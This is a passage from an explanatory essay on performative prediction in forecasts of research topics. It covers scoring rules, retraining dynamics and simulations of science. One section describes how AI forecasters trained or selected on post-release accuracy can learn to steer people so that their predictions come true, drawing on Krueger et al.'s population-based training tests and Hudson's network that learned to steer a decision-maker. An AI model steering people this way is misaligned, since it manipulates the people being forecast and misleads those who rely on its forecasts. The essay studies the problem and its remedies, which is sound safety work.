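The right-hand side contains the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the distance between the two populations, meaning the smallest average change to the examples that would turn one population into the other. If nobody reads the forecasts, ε is 0. If a large funder allocates its budget by them, ε may be large, because a slight revision of the model could change what hundreds of people work on. (Performative power, a related measure, captures how much a system can change people's behaviour through its outputs.)

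A model can now be good in two senses:

- θ_S is performatively stable if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of all models θ.
- θ_O is performatively optimal if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of all models θ.

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own release produces, so developers who retrain on that data get the same model back. They can check whether a model is stable with data they already have. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never give developers a reason to change them. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder because each alternative has to be tested on the data that its own release would have produced, and nobody has those data.

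In the bandwagon field, the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the forecast share, and the loss is squared error. Suppose also that big topics are harder to predict than small ones, with outcomes typically varying by a quarter of their average, R(θ). The stable forecast is still 20%. It is right on average, and its typical error is 5 points. The optimal forecast is 12.7%, which leads to an average share of 14.9%. It is about two points too low on average, but its typical error is only 4.3 points because it keeps the topic smaller and so easier to predict. It isn't stable, since retraining on the new data would raise it to 14.9%.

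### Learning and steering

The risk of a new model θ on the data it produces splits into two parts. Let φ be the model in use now:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on the field as it is today. Developers lower it by learning, which is what machine learning has traditionally studied. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by shifting the field. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the risk through this term "steering".

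Suppose the developers of the bandwagon tool replace the stable forecast of 20% with the optimal 12.7%. The stable forecast has a risk of 25 squared percentage points. The new forecast has a much higher risk on today's field, 78, but the bracket is −59, so the total is 19. The new forecast is therefore more accurate after release, although it contains no new knowledge about the field. All of the gain comes from steering for accuracy, which means lowering the error by influencing the people being forecast. The new forecast would do worse in a backtest, which measures only the first term. Whether a system trained to predict well would find such a forecast depends on how it is trained and can't be determined from the equation.

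### When retraining settles down

Most developers retrain on new data and release the result without thinking about R at all. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this routine leads to a stable model under three conditions. The distribution map is ε-sensitive. The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature γ, so that each population has one clear best model. The loss is also β-smooth in z, which means that changing an example by one unit changes the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, by at most β. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model θ_S, and after k rounds

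‖θ_k − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k ‖θ_0 − θ_S‖

To see why, suppose we release two models θ and θ′ and retrain each on the population it produces. The two populations differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, which changes the slope of the loss by at most β times that amount. Because the loss curves upwards with strength γ, a change in its slope moves its lowest point by at most that change divided by γ. The retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original two. If this factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together, so they converge to the same model from any starting point.

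For a one-number forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, where ε is the steepest slope of R in either direction. The bandwagon response meets this condition with a slope of 0.7, but the avoidance response, with a slope of −1.2, and the threshold response, with a slope of 2, do not. The theorem therefore extends the slope rule from the earlier examples to models with any number of parameters. It improves on the 1954 result by supplying a procedure as well as a proof of existence, and it applies even to models that could not predict perfectly in private. But no one has measured ε for a research community, so nobody knows whether any real forecaster of research meets the condition.

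### When the influence is strong

Hardt argues that retraining can work even when a model's influence is strong, if part of the outcome, such as the quality of an item, does not depend on the model. One remedy is to penalize large predictions during training with strength δ. In the straight-line case, retraining then converges exactly when the size of the slope is below 1 + δ. A penalty of 0.5 is enough for the avoidance field, but the forecast then settles at 11.1% while the share settles at 16.7%. The developers need to know the slope to convert the 11.1% into the correct forecast of 13.6%.

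The other remedy is to rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. It works when only the order of the predictions matters, as in a tool that ranks topics. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches the one that the model-independent part would give, however strong the positive feedback. In his example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on display order and 10% on quality, and repeated training eventually ranks items by quality.

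This is encouraging, but I think it is less useful to a research field than to a video platform. At 90% influence, each round removes only about a tenth of the remaining error, so a tenfold reduction takes about 22 rounds. A platform might retrain that many times in a month, but a topic forecaster that retrains once a year would need two decades, and the merits of the topics would change in that time. The result also assumes that all topics respond equally to being forecast. Hardt's more general formula lets the response vary, and the ranking can then be wrong. Suppose topic A has a model-independent share of 6% and a slope of 0.7, and topic B has 10% and a slope of 0.2. Their stable forecasts are 20% and 12.5%, so topic A ranks first despite its smaller model-independent share.

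In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop every assumption about how people respond. Without such assumptions, a single stable model may not exist, as with the funder's cut-off. Even when one exists, finding it is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium of a complicated game once ε exceeds γ/β. They instead keep all the models that successive rounds of training produce and pick one at random for each prediction. They prove that this mixture becomes stable on average if the training method is no-regret, meaning that its average error eventually matches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex.

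The proof relies on no-regret guarantees, which hold for any sequence of data, including one that an opponent chooses after seeing each model. A field that reacts to forecasts cannot produce data that is harder to predict than such an opponent could. The models' average error on the data that resulted from their forecasts is therefore close to the best that any single model could have achieved on the same data, and random variation in the samples averages out.

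Stability in this sense is a weak requirement. In the field with the cut-off, a developer who starts at 10% and then publishes the average of past outcomes each year gets 10%, 15%, 12%, 13%, 12%, and the forecasts approach 12%. The topic's share keeps alternating between 15% and 9% because the funder starts and stops supporting it. No fixed forecast would have done better on those data, so the developer has no reason to change anything. But the forecast is wrong by about three percentage points every year, and researchers have to work on a topic with unsteady funding.

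### Where research communities break the assumptions

In the basic framework, the field responds to each model as if it were the first one released, and it finishes responding before the next one arrives. But earlier forecasts can have lasting effects on researchers. A student who spent four years on topic A because of an old forecast still knows topic A when the new one comes out. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) replaces D(θ) with a transition map, in which the new population depends on both the model and the current population. One of its examples has several groups, some reacting to the current model and others to older ones, which suits a field where students respond faster than funders.

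Delay in responding to forecasts can help or hurt. If half of the response in the avoidance field is to this year's forecast and half to last year's, the share is 0.30 − 0.6ŷ(this year) − 0.6ŷ(last year). The swings then shrink instead of growing, because people responding to this year's forecast and people responding to last year's rarely overreact at the same time. A developer who sees a calm field therefore can't conclude that its members respond weakly. In the bandwagon field, the same split only slows the approach to 20%.

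The framework also has only one forecaster. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) lets several forecasters move the same outcome, each with its own weight, much as hedge funds move the prices they predict in proportion to their capital, and examines when such systems converge and when they become chaotic. Suppose two companies forecast topic A's share, and the response to each has a slope of −0.6. Either company's forecasts alone would converge. But both companies train on the same published papers and so publish nearly the same number, and the combined slope is −1.2. Each company could measure its own influence correctly, conclude that retraining was safe, and still contribute to swings that grow every year. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to several forecasters and to fields with memory, though again only for random mixtures of models.

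The hardest assumption to meet is that we know how people will respond to a model. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, no known dataset records a real distribution map. Collecting one would mean releasing many different models and recording what people did after each, which could be expensive or unethical, and the data would cover only those models. Researchers have therefore tested most methods on invented responses or on real data with an invented response added.

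The survey also questions whether people respond to a model's parameters, as the definition of D(θ) allows, since they usually see only its predictions. It cites a remark by Izzo and colleagues that responding to parameters would be realistic only for a population of mostly data scientists. A research community may fit the theory better than the public does, because AI researchers could download an open forecaster, inspect it, and work out which abstracts it rates highly.

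### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

Perdomo's 2025 paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, comes closest to a complete answer to Morgenstern. It shows that a forecaster can always make calibrated predictions, however people respond to them and without knowing that response in advance. Calibrated means that of all the projects given a 30% chance of success, about 30% succeed. This can also hold within chosen groups, such as projects in one discipline or from new laboratories. The forecaster again trains step by step on the responses, then picks at random among the resulting predictors. With n observations, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The result holds even if the response is discontinuous, as with a funder's cut-off. Its main restriction is that each outcome must depend only on its own features and forecast, which is doubtful for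 grants that compete for one budget.

Perdomo then gives an example in which such a forecaster is as bad as possible. A project forecast to succeed with probability p actually succeeds with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between one half and a number just above it is right on average because the two errors cancel. About half of the projects succeed, as forecast. The average squared error is 0.25, the highest that any forecast could produce here, and a panel reading the forecasts would learn nothing about which projects to fund.

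A forecaster can reach the lowest error in this example, 0.01, either by giving every project a probability of 0, in which case 1% succeed, or by giving every project a probability of 1, in which case 99% succeed. Perdomo argues that calibration ignores what a forecaster could achieve by influencing outcomes, and that the goals of prediction need rethinking when predictions shape outcomes. Accuracy cannot supply those goals, since a forecast that makes nearly every project fail scores the same as one that makes nearly every project succeed. A developer could train on a different loss, such as one that falls as more projects succeed, but someone would first have to decide which outcomes the field should aim for.

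## Whether a system trained to predict well will also steer

In the bandwagon field, a forecast that was too low scored better than the correct one because it kept topic A small and easy to predict. A developer would need to know the response function to calculate such a forecast, but a training process might find one by trial and error, without anyone intending it. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have worried about this since at least 2017, mostly with far more powerful systems in mind. The risk depends on how developers train the system.

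### What different kinds of training reward

Many forecasting systems learn only from past data. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) trained a language model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that already had answers, and restricted the model to information from before a cutoff date. The model wrote several lines of reasoning for each question, each with its own probability, and was trained towards those whose probability was closer to the real outcome. Because the outcomes were already fixed, the training did not reward forecasts for influencing people. This kind of training favours the best estimate of y₀, the outcome if nobody reads the forecast.

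Retraining on data that earlier forecasts have influenced doesn't reward steering either. Each round compares candidate models on the same fixed data, so no candidate gains from having changed it. The forecasts can still move the field a long way, as in the threshold field. According to the forum post *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), training that ignores its own influence leads to a fixed point, and the starting point and the details of the search determine which one.

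Retraining can also mislead developers about how well a tool works. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that influence their existing users, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true and the wider population makes them false. A topic forecaster would have this problem if its subscribers wrote most of the papers in its training data and followed its forecasts, while everyone else avoided the crowded topics.

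Steering can increase a system's reward when developers base that reward on the accuracy of forecasts that people have read. Suppose a company gives several versions of a topic forecaster to different universities, waits a year, and keeps the version with the lowest error. A version could win by learning more about its university or by steering it, and the company couldn't tell which from the error alone. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that developers now train forecasting agents on realized events, market outcomes and delayed labels. Such training rewards steering only if people could act on the forecasts before the outcomes arrived.

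### Why accuracy favours a predictable field

In the threshold field, published forecasts of 5%, 15% and 45% all come true, so a developer who scores the forecast share gives each of them a perfect mark. Suppose the developer instead scores the forecast against each researcher's choice, recorded as 1 if she works on topic A and 0 if she doesn't. If the tool gives everyone the same probability p, and a share p of them do choose the topic, the expected squared error per researcher is

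p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The error is 0.0475 at 5%, 0.1275 at 15% and 0.2475 at 45%. A system selected on its score after release would therefore favour 5%. That is the most uniform of the three fields, with 95% of researchers making the same choice about topic A.

With many topics, the same calculation gives a lower error when researchers are concentrated in fewer topics. If each researcher picks one topic and the tool correctly forecasts a share p_i for each topic i, the squared error summed over the topics averages 1 − Σp_i² per researcher. This is 0.90 when ten topics have equal shares, and 0.675 when one topic has 55% of researchers and the other nine have 5% each.

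This assumes that every researcher gets the same forecast. A tool that makes personal forecasts could score perfectly in a field where half the researchers always choose topic A and the other half never do. It would score better by keeping people in their established specialities, which would make individuals more predictable without necessarily making the field less varied.

### Proper scoring rules

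Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Someone who thinks a project has a 40% chance of success worsens her expected score by reporting 30% or 50%. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is also strictly proper.

The guarantee assumes that the report doesn't change the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), a forum post that Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson worked on, showed what can go wrong when the report does change the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues extended the results in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

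Suppose a project's chance of success is R(p) = 0.30 + 0.25p once a funder publishes the forecast p, because a good forecast attracts collaborators. The fixed point is 40%, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 35% leads to a 38.75% chance of success and an expected error of 0.23875. The second forecast is wrong, yet it scores better. The reason is that the expected error has two parts:

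expected error = (p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p))

The first part measures how far the forecast misses, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. Lowering the forecast from 40% to 35% adds a little to the first part but takes more off the second, because the chance of success moves away from 50%. For the best-scoring forecast, provided it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the miss is

p − R(p) = R′(p) × (p − ½)

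where R′ is the slope of R. The miss is zero only if the forecast is 50% or if readers don't respond to small changes in it. In the threshold field, R is flat around 5%, so the best-scoring forecast there is also correct. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is exceptional. For any smooth, strictly proper rule, and under mild assumptions about how responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

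When forecasts influence researchers more strongly, the best-scoring forecast can be much less accurate. In the bandwagon field, where the slope is 0.7, a developer who scores each researcher's choice would get the lowest squared error from a forecast of zero. Topic A would still attract 6% of researchers, giving an average squared error of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for the correct forecast of 20%. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but its best forecast is only about 2%, which leads to a share of about 7%.

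The forum post compares such a forecaster to a trader who holds securities that pay out if an event happens. Because of this stake, she may buy more of them at a loss if her purchase makes the event more likely.

The forecast that scores best can lead to the outcome people least want. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of the probability of a bank run. Readers react to the forecast, and the resulting probability of a run matches it at three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. Expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it does not favor the forecast under which the bank will probably survive. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely under their response function.

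Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For yes/no questions, the best-scoring forecast misses by at most half the steepest slope of R under squared error, and by at most about 0.22 times that slope under the logarithmic score. A specially built rule can make the miss as small as we like, but it has to penalize a mistake near one probability vastly more than an equal mistake near another, which would make it hard to train on. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small miss.

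### Whether training would find such forecasts

These results show which forecast scores best, but training may never reach that forecast. Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a prediction machine, raised the question for alignment researchers. Readers disagreed about whether a machine that learns through small corrections to its errors would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default.

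In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), John Maxwell considered a version of the machine that models most of the world roughly and models a part in detail only when that improves its predictions. Such a machine might never model itself in detail, but Maxwell suggested that it could still produce self-fulfilling prophecies if it came to believe in "superpredictors". If it assumed that every announcement by a superpredictor comes true, it could rate many different announcements as equally correct.

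Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested small learning systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and "revealed" if the training method would lead a capable enough system to adopt that behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden".

In the simplest test, a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best honest forecast for both is zero. If it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The system can therefore accept a worse score now in return for an easier task later. Ordinary training, which adjusts the system to reduce its current error, almost never taught it to act on this incentive.

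Krueger and colleagues often revealed the incentive when they added population-based training, which trains many systems in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A system that had made its own task easier could have a lower error when the systems were compared, and so be copied. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made this behaviour more common. A company that keeps the best of several topic forecasters runs a slow version of this procedure.

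Avoiding selection between versions doesn't remove all the risk. In a second test, Krueger and colleagues set a reinforcement learner (a system that learns from rewards) to ignore future rewards and used no selection. In three of five runs it still learned to give up reward now for reward later. It had picked up a correlation between its previous action and its current one.

They also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article raised her interest in its subject, and users who saw what they liked became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more, and the audience typically ended up with only one type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak predictors can't exploit the incentive. The topic forecasters in *PreScience* may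 also be too weak to exploit it, since they barely do better than extending the trend.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the systems among copies of the environment, so that if one system made a copy easier to predict, the next system there would benefit instead. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender simulation. It also assumes that the copies don't influence one another. That assumption would fail if a company rotated its forecasters among universities, because researchers read papers from other universities.

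*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways that steering could arise unintentionally. It could come from selection pressure, including competition between companies, or from a model searching through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. It could also arise if developers build powerful models by some method other than gradual updates, or if a model trained only on history behaves differently once its forecasts have influence. Because of this last possibility, training on past data removes the reward for steering but does not rule steering out.

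### What experiments on trained models have found

Hudson also ran an experiment in which a small neural network learned to steer. The network predicted what would follow from each of eight actions, and a simulated decision-maker used those predictions to choose one. Hudson trained the network through the decision-maker's response, so the training rewarded any influence on the choice that made the outcome easier to predict. The network's forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

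Hudson prevented steering by scoring forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score was its accuracy minus its rival's, so making the outcome more predictable raised both accuracies but improved neither score. The same scoring also reduced steering in a network that had already learned to steer. Hudson's proof covers forecasts of what will happen if the decision-maker takes a particular action, so a funder using this method would have to request a forecast for each decision she could make.

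The experiment shows that a network can learn to steer when its training includes the effect of its forecasts on outcomes. Hudson deliberately included that effect, so the result doesn't show how often steering would appear without it. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a language model or a released forecaster learning to steer people to make its forecasts more accurate, and none appears to have tested thoroughly for this and found nothing.

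*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models, after the later stages of training, can recognize text they have written and respond with less varied output. In the first stage of training, a model cannot influence the text it predicts, so it has no incentive to do this. The finding concerns a model's effect on its own later input, not its effect on people.

Rising prediction accuracy is weak evidence that a system has learned a strategy. In an experiment described in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI system's predictions about participants rose from 50.7% to 59.2% accuracy over repeated rounds. The system followed a fixed rule throughout, and the gain came entirely from participants adapting to it.

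### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In their design, the counterfactual oracle, people normally read the answer, but occasionally, at random, an automatic process withholds it, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

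reward = I × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, o is the answer and F is the real outcome. I is 1 if the process withholds the answer and 0 if people read it. The system earns nothing from answers that people read, so it gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer is the outcome to expect if nobody reads it, which for topic A is 12%.

The experiment used 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was withheld, the company made its usual profit. When people read the forecast, the profit was 70% of the usual amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise make 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Over training, the error fell to zero on withheld forecasts but not on published ones.

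The first objection to this design is that its forecasts can be wrong as soon as people read them. For some purposes that doesn't matter. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that lead people to prevent what is predicted. A funder looking for topics that will be neglected without her help also needs the forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. But a student who wants to know how crowded topic A will be needs the 15% figure.

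The second objection is that developers need real cases in which nobody read the forecast. Suppose a tool covers 202 topics, as *PreScience* does, and withholds 5% of its forecasts each year. That gives about ten unread topics a year, but the other 192 published forecasts may draw researchers towards those ten or away from them. Withholding every forecast for a year would avoid this, but at the same rate only one year in twenty would be usable. Other companies' forecasts would interfere too. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against putting a withheld question to a second oracle, because the first could then base its answer on what people will do after reading the second oracle's answer.

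Forecasts of project success are harder still, because a funder can find out whether a project would succeed only by running it. For such questions, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest an oracle that can only choose from a fixed list. The funder would support the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. The funder would also have to keep secret which project the oracle chose, or that project might do better just because collaborators had heard about the choice.

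Developers already have a large set of papers written before these tools existed, when researchers couldn't have read their predictions. A model trained on those papers forecasts roughly what would happen if nobody read its forecasts. But the set doesn't grow, and the field it describes becomes less like the present one every year.

The other option is to imagine cases in which no one reads the forecast. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* withholds forecasts only inside the system's model of the world, so the system's answers are only as good as that model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking for the probability of an event assuming the system's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. It also notes that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer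 could look valid. A tool trained on records of a field that had always read its forecasts might come close to this problem.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a system predict the effects of its own forecasts but keeping those effects out of its training signal. The system would learn from a fixed dataset. Developers would not choose between saved versions by how accurate their forecasts were after release, because that would create pressure to steer. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code would pick one using explicit criteria that people can audit. In the threshold field, someone would have to state openly why the tool should publish 5%, 15% or 45%.

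Bengio and colleagues offer a formal argument and a list of requirements but have not yet built the system. Their design allows a later training run to include the observed outcomes as ordinary data. A research field could therefore drift as developers retrained the tool, even though training would not reward any version for moving the field.

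## Simulations of research communities that use AI

Researchers can't observe a real field over the same period both with and without a published forecast, but they can simulate both cases. Modellers run an artificial community with and without an AI system and compare the results. The drawback is that the modellers also decide how the community reacts. In an agent-based simulation, many simulated individuals, called agents, follow either written rules or a language model, and their actions together produce the group's behaviour. Anyone can inspect the response function assumed in written rules, whereas a language model's responses come from its training and nobody has to write them down.

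### One adviser for a hundred teams

In 2024, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned that AI tools could create "monocultures" in science, in which researchers all work the same way while believing they are exploring widely. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) builds a rule-based simulation to find out when monocultures would form and when they would do harm.

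Each of their 100 agents stands for a research team. A team's strategy is a list of 20 yes/no decisions, such as whether a drug project should use a particular machine-learning method. Ten of the decisions are computational, and the AI can advise on those. The other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial, are beyond its reach. Each decision makes a contribution φ between 0 and 1, and the score of a strategy d is the average:

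f(d) = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₂₀) / 20

The computer draws the contributions at random for each run and rescales the scores so that the best possible strategy scores 1.

Each decision's contribution depends on that decision and K others. If K were 0, a team could find the best option for each decision separately. In the main runs K is 9, so changing one decision also changes the contributions of about nine others. A team can therefore get stuck on a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a much better one exists.

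Modularity (ρ) is the share of these dependencies that stay within the same group of ten decisions. At ρ = 1, the computational decisions depend only on one another. At ρ = 0.6, four in ten dependencies cross into the other group, so the value of a computational method depends heavily on how the team does the rest of its work.

Each team starts with a random strategy and does one thing per round:

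- With a probability of 10%, it looks at the teams it has contact with and copies the whole strategy of the most successful one, if that is better than its own.
- Otherwise it may ask the AI. The probability of asking, called the use rate, ranges from 12.5% to 87.5% across settings.
- If it doesn't ask, it changes one decision at random from those it is competent to judge (ten in the main runs), and keeps the change if its score rises.

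A failed attempt still uses up the round. Fazelpour and colleagues simulated each setting 1,000 times and compared it with identical communities that had no AI. Within 100 rounds, the teams in nearly every community, with or without AI, had settled on the same strategy. The AI could therefore change how long the teams' strategies differed and how good their final strategy was.

When a team asks for advice, the simplest adviser tells it to copy the ten computational decisions of the team with the highest current score. The adviser gives every team the same answer, as a public forecast does, and takes its data from the community it advises, as the topic forecaster does.

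An invented example shows how this advice can fail. Three teams are developing a drug for a neglected disease. Each has made two computational decisions: whether to screen compounds for potency or heat stability, and whether to design a daily pill or a monthly injection. Each has also decided whether to work with hospitals or village clinics.

| Computational decisions | Score with hospitals | Score with village clinics |
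|---|---|---|
| Potency, daily pill | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Potency, monthly injection | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Heat stability, daily pill | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Heat stability, monthly injection | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Team 1 leads with a score of 0.8 for a potent daily pill for hospitals. Team 2 scores 0.6 with a heat-stable daily pill for village clinics. Team 3 has the same pill as Team 2 but works with hospitals, and scores 0.5. The adviser tells Teams 2 and 3 to focus on potency instead. Team 3 rises to 0.8. Team 2 would fall to 0.3, perhaps because the village clinics have no refrigerators, so it rejects the advice and wastes a round. If it had tried a monthly injection in that round, it would have scored 1.0.

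If Team 2 then copies Team 1's whole strategy, it rises to 0.8 and all three teams use the same strategy. No single change improves on that strategy, so the community never finds the best one. In a fully modular problem, computational decisions that work better with hospitals would also work better with clinics, so Team 2 would not have had this reason to reject the advice. The community could still get stuck if every team copied the leader's methods before anyone had found better ones.

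### What the advice did to the community

The uniform adviser reduced diversity by 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity as the number of decisions on which two teams differ, averaged over all pairs of teams and summed over the rounds.

Despite the loss of diversity, communities with AI ended with better strategies than those without it when modularity was at least 0.8 and teams asked the AI at low to moderate rates. When modularity was 0.7 or lower, the AI helped negligibly at best, and at high use rates it made the final outcome worse. Teams then either converged too soon on the current leader's methods or wasted rounds on advice that didn't suit them.

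A short evaluation of such a tool can miss later losses. In the first ten rounds, the adviser raised the average score substantially, however many decisions the teams could judge on their own. By the end, communities whose teams could judge only five decisions had kept a small gain. Communities whose teams could judge 15 were often worse off than they would have been without the adviser, because they had more to lose from giving up their own exploration.

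A developer might try to preserve diversity by varying the advice at random. The randomised adviser copies the computational decisions of a team drawn from the top tenth, instead of always copying the leader's. This kept the benefits of the uniform adviser in modular problems, even at high use rates. It didn't help in less modular problems, because it only changed which unsuitable advice a team received.

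Personalised advice improved results in more settings, including at low modularity. This adviser uses the asking team's full strategy to recommend the one computational change that would raise that team's score most. In the example, it would tell Team 3 to switch to potency and Team 2 to a monthly injection. At lower use rates, personalised advice also kept diversity at or slightly above the level without AI.

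The personalised adviser might have succeeded just because it suggests smaller changes than the uniform one. To check this, Fazelpour and colleagues built another adviser that copies all ten computational decisions from whichever other team's decisions would work best for the team asking. It also did much better than the uniform adviser, so the tailoring itself matters.

Personalised advice helped least on fully modular problems, where randomised advice did slightly better. This may be partly because always taking the best next step leads each team to the nearest strategy that no single change can improve. An adviser that could recommend two changes at once did better. Communities also gained more when teams focused their own exploration on decisions the AI couldn't advise on.

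These results are probably too favourable to AI advice. The personalised adviser knows the true effect of every change, whereas the models in the CUSP tests did little better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. A version of the adviser that sometimes recommended a random change did slightly worse, though the overall pattern was the same. But teams in the model also know at once whether a change has helped, so bad advice wastes at most one round, while a real team may need years to find out.

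The model also leaves out competition. A team's score depends only on its own strategy, so being first brings no reward and a crowded topic is no less attractive. A forecast that a topic will grow would therefore give these teams no reason to change what they do. The model provides evidence about the effects of recommendations, but studying the effects of forecasts requires agents whose scores depend on what others do.

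### Readers who see what others chose

Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave agents information about other agents' choices. He adapted a 2006 experiment on how people choose music. Each of his 1,000 agents was a fresh call to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received, in random order, the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and chose any number of them to read in full.

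The agents formed ten communities of 100 and chose one after another. In five communities, each agent saw how many earlier agents in its community had picked each paper. Agents in the other five saw no counts.

| Outcome | No counts | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Different papers chosen in one community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Different papers chosen across all five communities | 90 | 73 |
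| Papers that received 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Gini coefficient of choices | 0.753 | 0.844 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every paper is equally popular and approaches 1 if a few papers receive all the choices. Agents who saw the counts chose fewer papers, which could have changed the coefficient. To check this, Chupilkin randomly discarded choices until every community had the same total, and the gap remained.

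Most of the narrowing happened around papers that the model favoured anyway. The popularity rankings in the two conditions were almost the same (correlation 0.953). But chance differences at the start lasted longer when agents could see the counts. If a paper was ten percentage points more popular than usual among a community's first ten agents, it was 3.1 points more popular among the next 90 when the counts were visible, and 0.2 points when they weren't.

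A second experiment tested whether apparent popularity alone could lead agents to choose a paper. Chupilkin took 20 papers with middling appeal and created ten pairs of ten-agent communities. In one community of each pair, a random half of the papers started with five fake selections. In the other community, the other half did. Agents chose a paper 60% of the time when it had this head start and 14.45% of the time when it didn't. The gap was no smaller among the last five agents than among the first five.

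This is very close to Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. The same papers won in one community and lost in the other, depending on where they had received the false count. Papers with the head start gained six real selections on average, compared with about one and a half for papers without it. Someone who saw only those totals would conclude that the papers with the head start were more interesting.

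The 45.55-point gap overstates the effect of boosting a single paper if boosted papers took attention from the others. Every community had ten papers with a head start, so the experiment had no community without boosted papers for comparison. The numbers were also counts of supposed past choices, and a forecast of future popularity might have less influence.

Choosing what to read also differs from choosing a research topic. An agent loses nothing when others read the same paper, so it has little reason to avoid popular papers, but a researcher who picks a popular topic faces more competition. In *IdeaTaste*, agents spread out slightly when they saw how common each task was, covering 39 tasks instead of 36. Language models may therefore follow the crowd in one setting but not in another, so it is risky to apply a response function from one experiment elsewhere.

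The experiment is still relevant to AI tools that search the literature, even if it doesn't resemble human behaviour. These tools already choose papers for researchers, often with citation counts and download rankings in view. In the experiment, the agents' choices correlated only modestly with the papers' real citations (0.288 without counts and 0.243 with them) and hardly at all with downloads (0.044 and 0.027). Researchers who rely on such an agent may therefore read different papers from those their colleagues would have chosen.

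### Ten simulated years of careers

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia?*, simulated a longer stretch of scientific life. Each simulated year has six phases:

1. Researchers choose a research direction and may form collaborations.
2. They submit papers and cite earlier ones.
3. Three reviewers score each submission.
4. Conferences accept the best-scoring papers, and authors remember the outcome.
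5. University researchers apply for grants.
6. Researchers decide whether to abandon, revise or resubmit rejected papers.

Each year's results carry over into the next. Accepted papers become literature that others can cite, and publication records influence grants. Researchers also have a budget, which starts at 100 units in many of the experiments, and they leave if they run out of money. A project costs 10 units a year, a resubmission costs 5 and a grant brings in 20.

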